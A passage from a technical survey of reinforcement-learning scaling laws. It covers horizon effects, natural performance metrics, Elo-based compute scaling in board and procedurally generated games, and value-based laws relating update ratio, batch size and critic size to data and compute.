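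The assumption of independent steps also removes much of what makes long tasks hard. In Dota 2, a move can affect the outcome many minutes later, so distant rewards carry information as well as noise, and an agent trained with a short horizon would miss that information. The MNIST agent doesn't have to explore either, since it sees the same variety of digits however badly it performs. Hilton and colleagues speculate that the horizon that matters in other games is the delay between the actions an agent is currently learning and their rewards. This delay could lengthen during training as the agent moves on to skills whose rewards come later. Training design could also shorten it. According to *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of research at Epoch, practice on easier versions of a task can reduce the long-horizon data needed.

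Later theory covers tasks whose steps are connected. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) derives upper bounds on gradient variance for episodes of H steps. If an episode earns a single reward between 0 and 1, the bound grows in proportion to H, because the estimate multiplies that reward by a sum of H terms. If rewards add up over the episode, standard bounds grow as H³, because the total reward can be as large as H and the variance depends on its square. The actual variance may grow more slowly than these bounds, but they show that the straight line found with MNIST need not hold for games in which points accumulate.

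Wei and colleagues also measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, with episodes of 5, 25 and 200 steps, and found that it was larger relative to the gradient in longer episodes. In one of the tasks, balancing a pendulum, they compared a method that learns to predict future rewards, which reduces noise but can introduce errors, with one that doesn't learn such predictions. With 5-step episodes, the second method needed 4 episodes per update to overtake a version of the first that relied heavily on its predictions. It needed 256 with 25-step episodes and about 65,000 with 200-step episodes. This is consistent with longer tasks needing more data to average out the noise, but the comparison did not measure the total data needed for a given score.

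### Scores that already follow a power law

In two of their environments, Hilton and colleagues found what they call a natural performance metric, a measure that follows the law without a freely fitted f. Because its formula is fixed, it can be extended to scores that no agent has reached.

A CoinRun agent earns 10 points if it collects the coin at the end of the level and nothing otherwise. The natural metric is the fail-to-success ratio, F = (10 − R)/R, where R is the mean return. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of levels has a ratio of about 0.11. The team excluded early training, where F was above 0.5, and found that F fell as a power of compute on the frontier. Their table of constants gives an exponent of −0.475 in easy mode and −0.402 in hard mode, but the main text swaps the two values. The table's equations are consistent with each other, so the text is probably wrong.

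Under the easy-mode law, halving the fail-to-success ratio takes 4.3 times as much compute. Moving from 99 to 99.9 per cent success would take about 130 times as much. Intrinsic performance can't provide this kind of forecast. The forecast goes well beyond the best agents in the study, and the team did not test it. Using F instead of intrinsic performance raised the allocation exponent from 0.46 to 0.53 in easy mode and from 0.43 to 0.48 in hard mode, though the two fits also used different parts of the training data.

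Agents in Dota 2 are scored only by whether they beat their opponents, so the team used TrueSkill, a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings determines each player's chance of winning. At first, the compute needed grew exponentially with the rating. Each additional point took about 55 per cent more compute, so a gain of 10 points took 78 times as much.

This exponential law broke down for the strongest agents, whose ratings reached about 25. It predicted that the highest rating would take 1.8×10^18 FLOPs, but the intrinsic performance at that rating was about eight times higher than predicted. Hilton and colleagues suggest that the models were approaching a maximum rating, much as a language model's loss approaches its irreducible level. They tried two formulas with such a maximum, which placed it at 35 and 54. The data therefore could not establish how much better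 the agents might become, which limits the use of TrueSkill for forecasting in this experiment.

NetHack may be a third example. In the brief reinforcement-learning experiment by Tuyls and colleagues, the game score rose smoothly with compute, and they proposed the score itself as a natural metric. But a smooth rise in one game's score gives no reason to expect the same in another. CoinRun's ratio requires a game that agents either win or lose, and TrueSkill requires opponents, while StarPilot has no such obvious measure.

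### A rough comparison with human learning

Hilton and colleagues also used the fitted laws to compare human players with the predicted learning curve of an infinitely wide network, so that limited model size would not hold the agent back. With hard StarPilot slowed to three frames per second, a person can average around 20 points after a few episodes, or roughly ten minutes of play. The network would need 18 million interactions to reach that score, about 10,000 times as many as the person.

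Much of the difference arises because a person already recognises objects and understands that a spaceship should avoid bullets, while the network has to learn to interpret images from scratch. Dota 2 is a somewhat fairer comparison because the agent receives structured information about the game instead of raw images. The team estimates that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to match the infinitely large network after 5 billion interactions, which would make the person 100 to 1,000 times as efficient. They call this estimate crude and expect a smaller gap for agents whose networks have already learned useful representations from other data.

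## Reinforcement learning measured by win rates and Elo ratings

Unlike intrinsic performance, ratings based on wins could in principle let researchers forecast scores that no agent has reached, because they can extend a line fitted to the ratings past the strongest agent in the study. Studies of board games have found that such ratings rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, as they did at first in Dota 2. Zheng and colleagues have adapted the method to single-player games.

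### Why a straight line in Elo is a power law in odds

In the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, a player who leads by d points has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of winning, counting a draw as half a win. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a 400-point lead gives 91 per cent.

Suppose that an agent's rating r rises by s points whenever its training compute grows tenfold:

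r = s·log₁₀C + constant

Two agents trained with C₁ and C₂ FLOPs then differ by s·log₁₀(C₁/C₂) points. Putting this difference into the formula for the odds gives

odds = 10^((s/400)·log₁₀(C₁/C₂)) = (C₁/C₂)^(s/400)

The odds of winning are the ratio of the two agents' compute raised to the power s/400. If s is 200, the exponent is 0.5, and an agent needs four times its opponent's compute to win two games out of three.

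Elo ratings are based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength and sets the odds of one player beating another equal to the ratio of their strengths. A player's rating is 400 times the logarithm of that strength. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out that earlier researchers sometimes missed power laws because they plotted Elo, which is already logarithmic, against log compute and saw only a straight line.

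Hilton and colleagues' results for CoinRun follow the same law if we treat each level as the agent's opponent. The easy-mode exponent of 0.475 is equivalent to a gain of 190 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute.

The choice between win rate and Elo rating also affects whether progress appears to have a limit. If one agent has ten times the compute of another, their Elo ratings stay s points apart however much compute both receive, but their win rates against a fixed opponent both approach 100 per cent, so the gap between them shrinks towards zero. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that this convergence happens with any measure that has an upper bound, and they show that many bounded measures have a closely related unbounded one. In a game with a perfect strategy, though, Elo ratings must also stop rising, because no agent can do better than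 perfect play.

### Board games learned by self-play

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied Hex, a game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with their own pieces. The agents used AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that learns only from games against itself. Before each move, the program searches through possible continuations, and a neural network guides the search by picking out promising moves and estimating who will win. The network then trains on the results of these searches and games.

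Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9. On each board, agents with little compute played no better than chance, then ratings rose linearly with log compute until they levelled off at perfect play. Jones set perfect play at zero, so an agent's negative rating shows how far it is from perfection. In the linear range, the fitted slope was 510 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which makes the odds of winning proportional to C^1.28, where C is compute.

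An agent with twice its opponent's compute should therefore win about 71 per cent of games. Jones rounded this to two thirds and offered a toy model to explain it. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice the compute wins two times out of three. As Neumann and Gros note, a win rate of two thirds corresponds to an exponent of 1, or 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, so the toy model gives a somewhat shallower slope than the one Jones measured.

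The slope stayed the same across board sizes, a finding that *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) also highlights, but the line's start and end points changed. Adding one to the board's width multiplied the compute at which agents started to improve by about 4 and the compute needed for perfect play by about 7. Perfect play on a 9×9 board should therefore take about 118,000 times as much compute as on a 3×3 board. Jones also reports that the gap between random and perfect play widened by about 500 points with each increase in width.

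Jones used these regularities to predict results on larger boards from experiments on smaller ones. Zheng and colleagues overlook this test when they list the Hex study among those that did not validate their laws. However, Jones extrapolated to a harder version of the game, while Zheng and colleagues are concerned with extrapolating to a larger budget for the same game. A developer would want to do both, since the smallest experiments use an easier game and a smaller budget.

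An AlphaZero agent also uses compute while it plays, because a longer search finds better moves. Jones found that an agent with ten times the training compute could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search. For example, if an agent searches 150 positions per move, one with ten times its training compute should match it by searching 10. Training happens once, but search is repeated on every move, so extra training is the better choice for an agent that will play many games. Because the rating depends on both, a law relating Elo to training compute applies only to a particular amount of search.

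Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. They used networks with hidden layers between 4 and 256 units wide and trained each configuration six times. They had the agents play each other and calculated ratings for 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents.

When agents trained long enough that only network size N limited them, their playing strength grew as N^0.88 in Connect Four and N^0.87 in Pentago. Along the compute-efficient frontier, strength grew with compute C as C^0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. The trend held until agents came within about ten Elo points of a program that plays Connect Four perfectly.

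The allocation law follows from these two exponents if the best network for each budget always falls short of its fully trained strength by the same factor. N^0.88 is then proportional to C^0.55 along the frontier, so N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88), or C^0.62. For Pentago the exponent is 0.63. Neumann and Gros compared the predicted line with the sizes of the agents on the frontier, adjusting only its height, and it fitted well. They had not estimated its slope from those sizes, so the match is a check on the two laws, although it uses the same training runs.

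The exponents for the two games agree closely, even though a Connect Four player has at most 7 moves to choose from and a Pentago player has up to 288. Neumann and Gros suggest that there may be classes of games with the same exponents. A third game, Oware, gave lower exponents of 0.37 for compute and 0.49 for allocation, but its largest networks failed to train properly. Jones's slope for Hex is more than twice as steep as Neumann and Gros's. They could not explain the difference, but they mention the type of game and the network design as possible causes, since Jones made networks deeper as well as wider.

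Neumann and Gros also extended their allocation law to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, the DeepMind programs that mastered Go, chess and shogi. By this law, both programs could have used networks up to a hundred times as large for the same compute. They present this only as a possibility, because those games are far more complex and the programs used a different type of network. A small network also has the advantage of choosing moves faster.

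Test loss would have been a poor substitute for Elo in these experiments. Neumann and Gros compared the networks' outputs with a perfect solver's labels for positions from randomly played Connect Four games. As networks grew, their error in predicting the winner first fell slightly and then rose. Their error in choosing moves fell but remained far from the minimum, even though the largest agents played almost perfectly. Part of the reason may be that strong players rarely reach the positions that random play produces.

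### Elo for agents that play alone

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the idea to StarPilot and to Craftax, in which an agent fights enemies and descends through a program-generated dungeon. They trained the agents with A2C (advantage actor-critic), in which one network output chooses actions and another estimates future rewards.

Agents in these games don't play against each other, so Zheng and colleagues compare them on the same levels. They set aside 1,024 levels for each game, and every trained agent plays all of them. Each level counts as a match between any two agents. The agent with the higher return wins, and equal returns give each agent half a win. Zheng and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model to the win rates of all pairs to get the ratings, then shift them so that a policy that acts at random has a rating of zero.

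This method ignores how much one agent's return exceeds the other's. In StarPilot, winning by the 10-point bonus for finishing a level counts the same as winning by one point, so the bonus can't cause a jump in the ratings as it can in mean return.

Elo can also rank agents differently from mean return. Suppose one agent earns 60 points on four levels out of ten and nothing on the rest, while another earns 20 points on every level. The first has the higher mean return, 24 to 20, but the second wins six of the ten levels and so gets the higher rating. The model size with the highest Elo therefore may not have the highest mean return.

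Before comparing model sizes, Zheng and colleagues fitted laws for the learning rate and the batch size, which is the amount of experience in each update. They tried every combination of seven learning rates, seven batch sizes and four model sizes at each of seven budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOPs. Because the best run in such a search is partly a matter of luck, they resampled the runs 1,000 times at each budget, recorded the best run each time, and fitted the laws to all of these best runs.

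The best batch size grew as C^0.39 in StarPilot and C^0.26 in Craftax, while the best learning rate barely changed. To test these laws, Zheng and colleagues fitted them to budgets up to 10^16 FLOPs and applied the predicted settings at 10^17. In StarPilot, those settings gave a mean return of 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best settings in the search. In Craftax, the figures were 63.5 and 64.8.

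Zheng and colleagues then produced isoFLOP profiles at five budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOPs. They varied network width and trained each configuration ten times with different random seeds. They measured model size, M, in FLOPs per frame of experience, so compute equals M times the number of frames. At each budget, they fitted a parabola to Elo against log M. The peaks give the best model size and rating at each budget, so one set of experiments provides both an allocation law and a performance law.

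| Game | Allocation law | Performance law |
|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | M = 5.3·C^0.44 | Elo = 240.97·log₁₀C − 3186 |
| Craftax | M = 0.53·C^0.43 | Elo = 223.86·log₁₀C − 1987 |

In both games, a tenfold increase in compute should go toward a model about 2.7 times as large, trained on about 3.7 times as many frames. The slopes of 241 and 224 points correspond to odds exponents of 0.60 and 0.56. The next table compares them with the board-game results. The expected scores are calculated from the slopes.

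| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Odds exponent | Expected score against an agent with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 1.28 | 95% |
| Connect Four | 220 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 78% |
| StarPilot | 241 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 0.56 | 78% |

Four of the five exponents lie between 0.55 and 0.60, but this is weak evidence of a common law because the slope depends on the rules of the contest as well as on how well agents learn. If each StarPilot match compared the agents' averages over several plays of a level, luck would matter less, the better agent would win more often, and the slope would steepen even though the agents had not changed. Board-game ratings depend on similar choices. Neumann and Gros added a little randomness to their agents' moves so that games would not repeat, but kept it low because more would have reduced the rating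 differences.

### Predictions at ten and a hundred times the compute

Zheng and colleagues tested their laws at 10^18 FLOPs, ten times the largest budget in the fit. In StarPilot, the allocation law predicted a model size 31 per cent larger than the best size, but a model of the predicted size was rated only 8 points below the best model. In Craftax, the predicted size was within 3 per cent of the best, yet the model was rated 25 points below the best model. A 3 per cent error in size should not lower the rating more than a 31 per cent error does, so a difference of 25 points may well be noise.

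They also trained one model size per game at 10^19 FLOPs, again with ten seeds. The table compares the ratings with the performance law's predictions.

| Game | Compute (FLOPs) | Predicted Elo | Observed Elo | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10^18 | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | −40.8 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | +44.5 |
| StarPilot | 10^19 | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | −80.2 |
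| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | −80.9 |

At 10^18 FLOPs, one prediction was too high and the other too low, by similar amounts. At 10^19, both agents were rated about 80 Elo points below their predictions. An agent with the predicted rating would win about 61 per cent of levels against the trained agent. The fitted lines reach the observed ratings at about 4.65×10^18 FLOPs in StarPilot and 4.4×10^18 in Craftax, less than half the compute the runs used.

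Zheng and colleagues describe the extrapolation as reliable over two orders of magnitude. Measured from the fitted values at 10^17 FLOPs, the StarPilot agents achieved 83 per cent of the predicted improvement and the Craftax agents 82 per cent. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a large run is worthwhile, but the last tenfold increase in compute looks less encouraging. Between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOPs, the StarPilot rating rose by about 202 points, or 84 per cent of the rise implied by the fitted slope, while the Craftax rating rose by only 98 points, or 44 per cent.

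These percentages compare the best size at 10^18 with the only size at 10^19. Using the rating of the predicted size at both budgets gives gains of 210 and 123 points, or 87 and 55 per cent of the slope. The gains in Craftax still slowed considerably.

With only one model size at 10^19 FLOPs, we can't tell whether the performance law failed or the model was the wrong size. The StarPilot profile suggests that size alone is an unlikely explanation for that game. If a model 31 per cent too large loses 8 points, and the parabola keeps the same shape at the larger budget, the model would have to be more than twice or less than half the best size to lose 80 points. This estimate is rough because 8 points is within the noise. Other possible causes are the batch size and learning rate, whose laws Zheng and colleagues had fitted only up to 10^17 FLOPs, and a bend in the performance line itself.

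Mean return was harder to predict than Elo. Zheng and colleagues fitted a straight line in log compute to each. In StarPilot, the return line fitted the smaller runs well but extrapolated worse than the Elo line. In Craftax, it did not fit even the smaller runs, and its error at 10^18 FLOPs was very large. These results support Elo as the better choice for a straight-line law. Return might still be predictable with another curve, such as one that bends or approaches a maximum, but they report no such fit.

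The agents in the largest Craftax run also set a record, reaching 54.0 per cent of the maximum score, compared with 20.6 per cent for the previous best published result. They had seen 135 billion frames, about 34 times as many as the earlier agent, because Zheng and colleagues were trying to make the best use of compute rather than save data. A developer could not have predicted the 54 per cent from the forecast rating of 2,267, because that rating only estimates how often the agent should beat others in the study.

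Craftax also had a local exception at small budgets, where a smaller model temporarily overtook a larger one as compute increased. Zheng and colleagues left the lowest budget out of the Craftax hyperparameter fit.

### What a rating leaves out

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo ratings are relative to a closed group of agents and have no direct meaning for the task. If the reward represents something people care about, such as the number of parcels a robot delivers, we can't work out from a gain of 200 Elo points how many more parcels it will deliver.

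Large ratings also depend heavily on the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, a Craftax agent with 2,186 points has odds of about 290,000 to 1 against the random policy. Two agents meet on only 1,024 levels, far too few to measure such odds directly. The rating comes from combining many smaller differences between agents of intermediate strength, which is valid only if those differences add up as the model assumes.

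A single set of Elo ratings can't always reproduce the win rates between agents. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent of the time, and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two results imply that A beats C only 57 per cent of the time, so the fitted ratings can only approximate the three results. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows that such an approximation can put players in the wrong order even when their true order contains no cycles.

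Elo ratings also depend on which agents compete. Adding near-identical copies of one agent can change the ratings, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. The league in a scaling study contains many near-copies, because researchers train each configuration several times and try neighbouring model sizes. Ratings could therefore shift with the number of agents trained at each compute budget.

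It is hard to say how serious this is in practice. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis and people's preferences between language models, and rejected it for all eight. Elo and similar systems still predicted the next result better than more flexible systems in most of these datasets. Tang and colleagues attribute this largely to the small number of games per player, which gives flexible systems too little to learn from. With plenty of games, the flexible systems did better when the data violated the Bradley–Terry model. Zheng and colleagues' league has plenty of games, since every agent meets every other on 1,024 levels, so Elo's good record with sparse data is only limited reassurance.

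Neumann and Gros tested whether their result came from the choice of players. They built opponents of many different strengths by adding randomness to a perfect Connect Four solver, then recalculated the ratings without any games between two AlphaZero agents. The exponent for network size was almost the same. Zheng and colleagues publish no comparable check.

Elo has one external reference point, which is the rate at which a rating rises when a system makes independent attempts at a task and keeps the best one. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) calculate this rate in *When Agents Slow Down*. Suppose one side makes n attempts and the other m, with all scores drawn from the same continuous distribution. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first side wins with probability n/(n + m). Its odds of winning are n/m, which corresponds to an Elo lead of 400·log₁₀(n/m).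 Ten times as many attempts therefore add exactly 400 points, whatever the distribution of scores. The argument is the same as in Jones's toy model with random numbers.

Hex agents improved faster than this reference and agents in the other four games improved more slowly, but the comparison is loose. Liu and colleagues developed the reference for language-model agents that spend more tokens while working on a task, whereas the slopes for games measure improvement with training compute. A trained StarPilot agent can't submit the best of many attempts at a level. The reference also comes from direct comparisons between two sets of attempts, while the slopes for games come from a fit to a whole league and depend on how much luck each contest involves. StarPilot's slope of 241 is therefore not evidence that training on the game uses compute less efficiently than repeated guessing.

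## Value-based reinforcement learning and its different scaling quantities

Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning is as predictable as language modelling, but that its scaling laws relate different quantities. Their evidence comes from value-based methods, which store an agent's experience and learn from it repeatedly, whereas policy gradient methods usually discard experience after one or a few uses. Because stored experience can be reused, a developer has to decide how many times to update the network for each new step in the environment.

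### Learning repeatedly from stored experience

A value-based agent trains a network, called the critic, to estimate how much future reward will follow an action. The critic doesn't wait for the episode to end. It learns from the reward at the next step plus its own estimate of what comes after:

target = r + γ·Q(next state, next action)

Here r is the reward, Q is the critic's estimate, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the critic's estimate for the next action is 50, the target is 50.5. Training reduces the squared difference between the target and the critic's estimate for the current action. This method is called temporal-difference (TD) learning, and the difference is the TD error. The targets come from a slightly older copy of the critic, so unlike the next token in a text, they change as the critic learns.

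The agent keeps its experience in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. The updates-to-data ratio, σ, is the number of gradient steps (adjustments to the network) per new environment step. Raising σ from 1 to 8 gives the critic eight times as many updates from the same amount of experience, which uses more compute but can reduce the data the agent needs. This reduction matters most where experience is slow or expensive to collect.

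### The data needed to reach a fixed return

Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*. They used 12 simulated control tasks: seven from the DeepMind Control Suite, four from OpenAI Gym and one from Isaac Gym. For each suite, they used a different value-based algorithm and a fixed model size.

Too many updates can make the critic overfit to its stored experience. The team measured this by comparing the TD error on random samples from the buffer with the error on the 16 newest steps. Smaller batches reduced the overfitting because the critic saw each stored step fewer times. A high σ can also cause plasticity loss, in which the critic becomes less able to fit new targets. Earlier researchers linked this loss to growth in the network's weights, which a lower learning rate slows.

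The best batch size B and learning rate η therefore both fall as σ rises. For the Control Suite, the fitted rules are

B ∝ σ^(−0.47) and η ∝ σ^(−0.26)

with a separate coefficient for each task. If σ doubles, the batch should be 28 per cent smaller and the learning rate 16 per cent lower. For Gym, the exponents are −0.33 and −0.30. In supervised learning, developers often adjust batch size and learning rate together, but here the best values of the two were almost uncorrelated with each other.

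With these settings, the number of environment steps needed to reach a chosen return followed

D = D_min·(1 + (σ/s)^(−α))

D_min is the data the agent would need even with unlimited updates, much as the irreducible loss E remains no matter how large a language model is. The fit gave s = 0.45 and α = 0.74 for the Control Suite, and s = 4.02 and α = 0.69 for Gym.

The compute follows from the data:

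C = 10·N·B·σ·D

The factor is 10 instead of the 6 used for language models because each critic update takes three forward passes and one backward pass. Since the best batch size shrinks as σ rises, compute per environment step grows more slowly than σ. The table, calculated from the fitted constants, shows the data and compute needed relative to training with one update per step.

| σ | Data, Control Suite | Compute, Control Suite | Data, Gym | Compute, Gym |
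|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.24 | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 1.61 | 0.55 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 2.17 | 0.45 | 1.81 |

Going from one update per step to eight cuts the data needed by 55 per cent in Gym but only 28 per cent in the Control Suite, where the agent is already fairly close to the minimum data requirement at one update per step. Going below one update per step saves little compute in Gym. At σ = 0.5, the agent would need 9 per cent less compute but 44 per cent more data.

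The best σ, the number of updates per environment step, depends on how data is weighted against compute. Rybkin and colleagues combine the two into a single budget, F = C + δD, where δ is the number of FLOPs that one environment step counts as. As the target return and the budget increase, the best σ falls as about F^(−0.53), so a budget ten times as large calls for about 70 per cent fewer updates per step. The paper gives the same coefficient and exponent for the Control Suite and Gym, although their networks differ in size by a factor of over 30, so one of the formulas may have been copied by mistake.

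The team tested the laws on held-out results. In Gym, they left out either the two values of σ that needed the most data or the two that needed the most compute, and predicted these from the rest. In all three suites, they also predicted the best σ for the two largest budgets. The plots show good agreement, but the paper gives no numerical errors. In another test, they fitted the batch and learning-rate rules on σ between 1 and 8 and applied them outside that range. Agents trained with these rules needed less data than agents that kept a single tuned setting, especially at high σ.

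### Making larger critics useful

Rybkin and colleagues left model size out of their laws, though a developer with more compute would normally consider a larger network too. In value-based learning, larger networks often made agents worse. Training could diverge, or a large critic could overfit to early experience and then adapt poorly to later experience. Critics have therefore typically had only a few layers in tasks where the agent receives measurements instead of images.

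Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) addressed this with a design called SimbaV2, described in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It rescales the network's weight vectors to length 1 after each update, and it also rescales the features passed between layers to length 1. In their earlier design, Simba, the weights and gradients grew at different rates in different layers, so the early layers changed too fast relative to their weights and the output layers too slowly. SimbaV2 prevents this drift. It also rescales rewards and predicts a distribution of possible returns instead of a single average.

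On five hard humanoid tasks, Simba and SimbaV2 performed about equally well with a critic of 0.3 million parameters. As the critic grew to 17.8 million, Simba stopped improving but SimbaV2 kept improving. SimbaV2 could also use more updates without the periodic network resets that many other methods need. Its average score across 57 tasks rose from 0.848 at σ = 1 to 0.892 at σ = 2 and 0.911 at σ = 8. The last gain is small compared with the 95 per cent confidence intervals (±0.032 at σ = 2 and ±0.044 at σ = 8). A version without the normalisation did not improve at high σ, so the changes to rewards and predictions were not enough on their own.

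These changes don't remove every obstacle to scaling. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that neither a better architecture nor a better training method alone is enough to make TD-trained critics scale. Its most stable results came from combining modern architectures with methods that change which connections are active during training. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that overfitting and instability remain a problem, and it limits how far each update can change the critic.

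Replacing the TD target allowed much deeper networks. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained a critic to distinguish states the agent reached later in the same episode from states in other episodes. The labels come from recorded experience, not from the critic's own estimates. Increasing the depth from 4 to 64 layers improved performance 2- to 50-fold, with the largest gains on humanoid tasks. Standard TD methods performed no better, or got worse, with more than 4 layers.

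Performance improved in jumps as the networks got deeper. A simulated humanoid with a 4-layer network threw itself towards its goal, while one with 16 layers walked there. In a maze with a wall in its way, the humanoid fell at 64 layers but vaulted the wall at 256. A smooth law fitted to the shallower networks would not have predicted these changes.

Wang and colleagues also separated the network's ability to learn from the quality of the data it collects. They trained deep and shallow networks on experience gathered by a third agent. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third agent had a deep network, but both did poorly when that agent had a shallow network. Larger networks thus help partly by exploring more of the environment.

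### Why small critics need small batches

Critic designs that can benefit from greater size let researchers study how to divide compute between a larger network and more updates. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) used two such designs, SimbaV2 and the earlier BRO, in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*. They varied σ, batch size and network width together on three humanoid tasks and one task from the Control Suite.

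Fu and colleagues found that the best batch size depends on model size. A larger batch gives a more precise estimate of how to change the critic, and it lowered the TD error on training data for every model size. On validation data, however, the error of small critics stopped falling or rose as the batch grew, a problem they call TD-overfitting. Large critics could use much larger batches before this happened.

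The proposed explanation is that a small critic can't easily change its estimate for one situation without changing it for others. Its errors then become part of its own future targets. A large batch makes each update follow those poor targets more closely, while the noise in a small batch limits this effect.

To test this, the team trained a second critic to fit the first critic's targets without influencing them. When the first critic was small, the second had a high validation error at any size, but when the first was large, even a fairly small second critic could fit the targets well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network learning from them.

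The fitted rule for the largest useful batch is

B = a/(σ^p·(1 + b·N^(−q)))

where a, b, p and q are positive constants. It rises with model size towards a limit and falls as σ increases. For a humanoid learning to stand, with σ = 1, it gives a batch of about 470 for a critic with 1 million parameters and 720 for one with 10 million.

The rule's average error was 49 per cent, but this matters little because agents with batches four to eight times the predicted size needed only 19 per cent more data. The constants give less support for a general law, since the exponent for model size, q, ranged from 0.07 to 12.7 across the four tasks.

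### Dividing compute between model size and updates

Fu and colleagues extended the earlier data law with a term for model size. In the form used for their printed constants, it is

D = D_min·(1 + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β)

They take compute to be proportional to σ·N·D. For a fixed amount of data, the cheapest combination is therefore the one with the smallest product σ·N. Increasing either σ or N by 1 per cent raises compute by the same amount. At the best combination, both increases must also save the same amount of data, which gives

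α·(a/σ)^α = β·(b/N)^β

This is the same kind of balance that produced Hoffmann's allocation exponent. It implies that N ∝ σ^(α/β).

The averaged fit for seven medium-difficulty Control Suite tasks provides an example:

D = 372,000·(1 + (1.26/σ)^1.01 + (633,000/N)^0.89)

Suppose a developer can collect 744,000 steps, twice the minimum. The two penalty terms must then add to 1. The balance condition divides this into 0.468 for σ and 0.532 for N. Solving (1.26/σ)^1.01 = 0.468 gives σ = 2.7, and solving (633,000/N)^0.89 = 0.532 gives N = 1.29 million. The table shows the same calculation for smaller amounts of data.

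| Environment steps | Updates per step (σ) | Parameters | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 744,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 million | 1.0 |
| 558,000 | 5.3 | 2.8 million | 3.2 |
| 465,000 | 10.5 | 6.1 million | 11.7 |

Reducing the data by a quarter takes 3.2 times the compute if critic size and σ increase together. If σ stayed at 2.7, the same reduction would take about 18 times the compute and a critic with about 31 million parameters. If the critic stayed at 1.3 million parameters, the reduction would be impossible, because the agent would still need about 570,000 steps of data however many updates it made.

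These constants come from the BRO team's earlier runs, which used a fixed batch size of 128, so better-tuned agents might need less data. The balance between the two resources also varies greatly by task, which averaging over several tasks hides. When σ doubles, the best model size increases by about 15 per cent for a humanoid learning to crawl but sixfold for one learning to stand in the same collection of tasks.

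The compute in this formula omits batch size, so it is also not a full count of FLOPs. Fu and colleagues left it out because processors can handle the samples in a batch in parallel, which means a larger batch adds little to the running time. But at σ = 8, they found that the best batch size varied by a factor of about 40 across model sizes. A developer who pays for total operations instead of running time could therefore reach a different allocation.

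### How far the predictions extend

Fu and colleagues fitted the data law for the four fully tested tasks using settings with σ up to 8 and critic widths up to 2,048. The average error was 10.0 per cent for the settings used in the fit, 14.9 per cent for settings between them, and 18.0 per cent for settings outside the range. The last group went up to σ = 16 and, in three tasks, a width of 4,096. They did not test that width in the fourth task because a critic of width 2,048 had already done worse than one of 1,024 at low σ.

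An error of 18 per cent is modest for a forecast of how much data to collect, but the law is also used to choose how to allocate compute, and the options' data requirements differ by similar amounts. Compared with the recommended combination, agents needed 11 per cent more data on average when only model size increased and 26 per cent more when only σ increased. The law was therefore accurate enough to be useful at these scales. The test covered only a doubling of σ and width, far less than the hundredfold increase in compute in Zheng and colleagues' study.

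Comparing the two value-based studies shows how uncertain a longer extrapolation would be. Both fitted a law for the Control Suite task in which a humanoid learns to stand. For a critic of 4.9 million parameters at σ = 8, Rybkin's law gives about 425,000 steps and Fu's gives 434,000. With unlimited updates, Rybkin's gives 380,000 steps and Fu's only 68,000, even though Fu's target return was higher and so should have required more data. The minimum amount of data evidently can't be estimated well from these runs, although both formulas include it as a constant.

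### Predicting the cost of a known score

Rybkin's and Fu's laws hold performance fixed and predict the resources needed to reach it, whereas Kaplan's law predicts performance. Intrinsic performance also measures a score by the resources it takes, but Rybkin's and Fu's studies additionally show how data and compute can substitute for each other.

The constants in the data law apply to one target return. Fu and colleagues made a separate fit for each of 20 target returns per task. They didn't connect the fits with a formula because return need not increase smoothly with resources. Both they and Rybkin's team used the total budget in place of return. They fitted the best allocation over the budgets needed for lower returns, then extrapolated to the larger budgets needed for higher returns. Fu's team used the lowest 15 returns for fitting and the highest five for testing.

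Agents in the study had already reached those five returns. For a budget larger than that of any existing run, the law can provide an estimate of how much data and compute to use, but not of the return the agent will reach. This helps explain why Zheng and colleagues, whose own laws forecast a rating, still wrote in 2026 that reinforcement learning lacked a guiding principle for predictable scaling.

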